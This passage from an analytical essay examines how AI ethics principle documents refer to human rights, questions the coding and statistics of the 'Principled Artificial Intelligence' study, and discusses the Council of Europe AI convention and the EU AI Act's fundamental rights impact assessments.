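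Raso and colleagues observed in 2018 that the French and Indian national AI strategies "barely mention" human rights, although each is over 100 pages long. Fjeld and colleagues still count the French strategy among the 23 documents that refer to human rights.

| Actor type | Documents that refer to human rights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Civil society | 4 of 5 | 80% |
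| Intergovernmental organisations | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Multistakeholder initiatives | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Governments | 6 of 13 | 46% |

The authors had expected to find fewer references from companies and more from governments. VentureBeat called the company figure encouraging because it suggested that companies were looking beyond profits, "at least on paper", but found the government figure less encouraging.

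The UN Guiding Principles may partly explain the company figure. They had been in place for seven years by 2018, and they gave companies a standard vocabulary and campaigners a standard to hold companies to. Some of the largest AI developers also belonged to the Global Network Initiative, whose eleven member companies commit to checking their effects on privacy and free expression and accept an independent assessment every two years. Governments may have seen less need to mention obligations that already bind them, or the officials who wrote national AI strategies may have been thinking mainly about economic growth.

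The differences between groups are less certain than the percentages suggest. A single document changes the civil society share by 20 percentage points and the intergovernmental share by 33. The gap between companies and governments rests on 21 documents, 13 of which refer to human rights. If those 13 were picked at random from the 21, seven or more would be company documents about 7% of the time. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" was therefore wrong about these documents, but there is only modest evidence that companies in general refer to human rights more often than governments do.

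Fjeld and colleagues found no trend over time. With so few documents, most of them from a period of about three years, they could have detected only a very large change.

### The draft figure and the Council of Europe's charter

The overall figure of 64% is also less certain than it seems. When Hilligoss announced the draft chart in June 2019, just under half of its 32 documents, or at most 15, referred to human rights. The final count is 23, at least eight more, although the sample grew by only four documents. Even if all four refer to human rights, they don't explain the rest of the increase, which is at least four documents.

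The team may have replaced some documents with others. It may also have reread the old ones and found references it had missed, or started to count looser mentions. The last possibility matters most because the share would then depend heavily on how broad the definition is.

One of the final codes also looks wrong. Three of the 36 documents come from intergovernmental organisations, and two of these are coded as referring to human rights. The OECD and G20 principles are identical, so the team presumably coded them the same way. The document coded as not referring to human rights would then be a charter on AI in courts from the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU.

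The charter is in fact largely about human rights. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted it in December 2018. The first of the five principles in CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2019) is respect for fundamental rights. In its presentation note, CEPEJ (2018) calls respect for human rights and non-discrimination "of fundamental importance" and says AI in courts must respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Fjeld and colleagues cite the charter in their discussion of human rights impact assessments.

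The coder may have looked only for UN instruments and passed over a European treaty, but a general mention of human rights was supposed to count. The omission may also have been a slip, which is easy to make when one person codes each document. Correcting it would raise the total to 24 of 36 (67%) and the intergovernmental share to 100%. There is also a good case for counting the charter among the documents that use human rights as a framework, which would raise their number from five to six (17%).

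### The case for human rights as a basis

Several people behind the report had already worked on AI and human rights. Hilligoss co-wrote the 2018 study, whose acknowledgements thank Fjeld and Nagy. In *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"* (2018), Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso wrote that human rights deserve "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI.

They argue partly that human rights have agreed meanings, or at least institutions that work on defining them. Yilma had complained that no recognised body decides what "fairness" means in AI principles. In human rights law, UN committees publish comments interpreting the treaties, and courts apply the treaties to particular cases. A company that promises "non-discrimination" in the human rights sense therefore cannot define the word entirely as it likes.

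Human rights law also offers a method for resolving conflicts between principles, as in the case of the loan applicant who objects to the bank's use of their payment history. Under the European Convention, states may limit the right to privacy only if the limit is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and goes no further than necessary. A law that lets banks see five years of missed payments could well pass this test, but one that lets them buy records of where applicants spend their evenings probably would not. This is closer to the German government's balancing than to IBM's promise that users always control their data, although a company may promise more than the law requires.

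Raso and colleagues add a way to assess how an AI system affects people's rights. They first establish how well the institution respected rights before it used AI, then ask what the system changes. Without the first step, people may blame AI for old problems or credit it with old successes.

Suppose 100 people who could repay a loan apply to a bank, and ten of them belong to a minority. Loan officers wrongly refuse ten of the 100, including one from the minority. Software then replaces the officers and wrongly refuses only six, but five of those are from the minority. Access to credit has improved overall, but the bank now turns away half of the creditworthy minority applicants instead of a tenth. A human rights assessment has to report both results, because the lower total alone would hide a question about the right to equality.

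Under the Guiding Principles, companies should carry out due diligence, which here means a continuing effort to find, prevent and reduce the harm they may do to people's rights. In the debate over cyberattacks, the same term refers to a state's duty. A company can check the quality of its training data and the choices of its designers before it releases a system, but it can't foresee everything that happens once people use it, so it has to keep checking. If the company causes harm, it should provide a remedy, and the state has a duty to make sure that victims can get one.

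### Objections

Human rights treaties bind states, but most AI comes from companies. The Guiding Principles set out a responsibility for companies to respect rights but aren't binding on them. The usual reply is that states must also protect people from abuse by companies, so a government that lets a bank discriminate may be breaking its own obligations. This helps only where the government is willing to act or a court can make it. Raso and colleagues largely accept this, and cite Richard Locke's study of labour standards in supply chains, which found that private programmes depend heavily on strong public rule-making.

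Others object that human rights leave too much out. According to Downes, one reply to the 2018 study argues that an act can be wrong without violating anyone's human rights. For example, nobody has a general human right to hear the truth, yet lying is often wrong. Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* similarly argues that AI could concentrate wealth and power without violating any specific right.

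OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* argues, by contrast, that human rights cover civil, political, economic, cultural and social life with "no blind spots". That is too strong, because a right can be recognized in law without it being clear what anyone must do to respect it. Raso and colleagues give the example of the right to work. Mass unemployment caused by AI would obviously burden that right, but human rights law doesn't specify what, if anything, a company owes the clerks its software replaces. They think governments must settle such questions of distribution through democratic politics.

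The policy institute Chatham House holds that ethics and human rights complement each other and that neither can replace the other. This seems the most defensible position. Human rights offer the most guidance on issues where courts have decided many cases, such as fair trials and privacy, and much less on how to share the gains from automation.

Remedies are a harder problem for the advocates, since the prospect of a remedy is one of the main attractions of human rights. Raso and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whom seven lenders reject and three accept. Some of the seven discriminated, but the applicant may never suspect it. To prove it, the applicant would need an expert to examine software that the lenders protect as a trade secret, and the case could cost more than it would win. If the harm is smaller than a lost loan and spread over many thousands of people, probably nobody will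 sue. Courts and complaint schemes are much better at handling large harms to a few people.

Finally, a company can mention human rights without changing what it does. When Google revised its principles in 2025, it dropped its specific promise about human rights but kept a general mention of them, so a coder applying the same rule today would still record a reference. The 88% figure for companies therefore shows that they know the vocabulary, but little about how they behave.

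Defenders can reply that even a promise that is easy to make gives campaigners and investors something to quote back at the company. This is useful to a limited extent, and more so when the company has also agreed to outside checks, as the members of the Global Network Initiative have.

### Human rights in binding rules

Since 2020, binding law on AI has also come to include human rights. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first international treaty of its kind, and opened it for signature that September. States that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with their human rights obligations, assess its risks, and give people whose rights it violates access to a remedy.

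The convention only partly solves the problem of companies. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or deal with the risks through other measures. States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

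The Council of Europe has also published practical guidance. Its *HUDERIA* (2024) gives public bodies and companies a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights and planning how to reduce the risks. CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025) gives courts a procedure for checking particular systems against the charter's five principles.

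The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so it would apply to the bank in the loan example. The Act phases in its duties over several years.

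Before first using the software, the bank would have to describe what it will use the software for, for how long and how often, and which groups of people this is likely to affect. It would then have to identify the specific harms those people face, explain how staff will oversee the software, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would also have to send the results to the public authority that supervises the market.

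This is considerably more than a mention of human rights in a list of principles. But the bank assesses itself, and the duty to assess doesn't on its own forbid the bank to go ahead if it finds a serious risk. A private company that uses AI to choose whom to hire generally doesn't have to carry out this assessment, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk.
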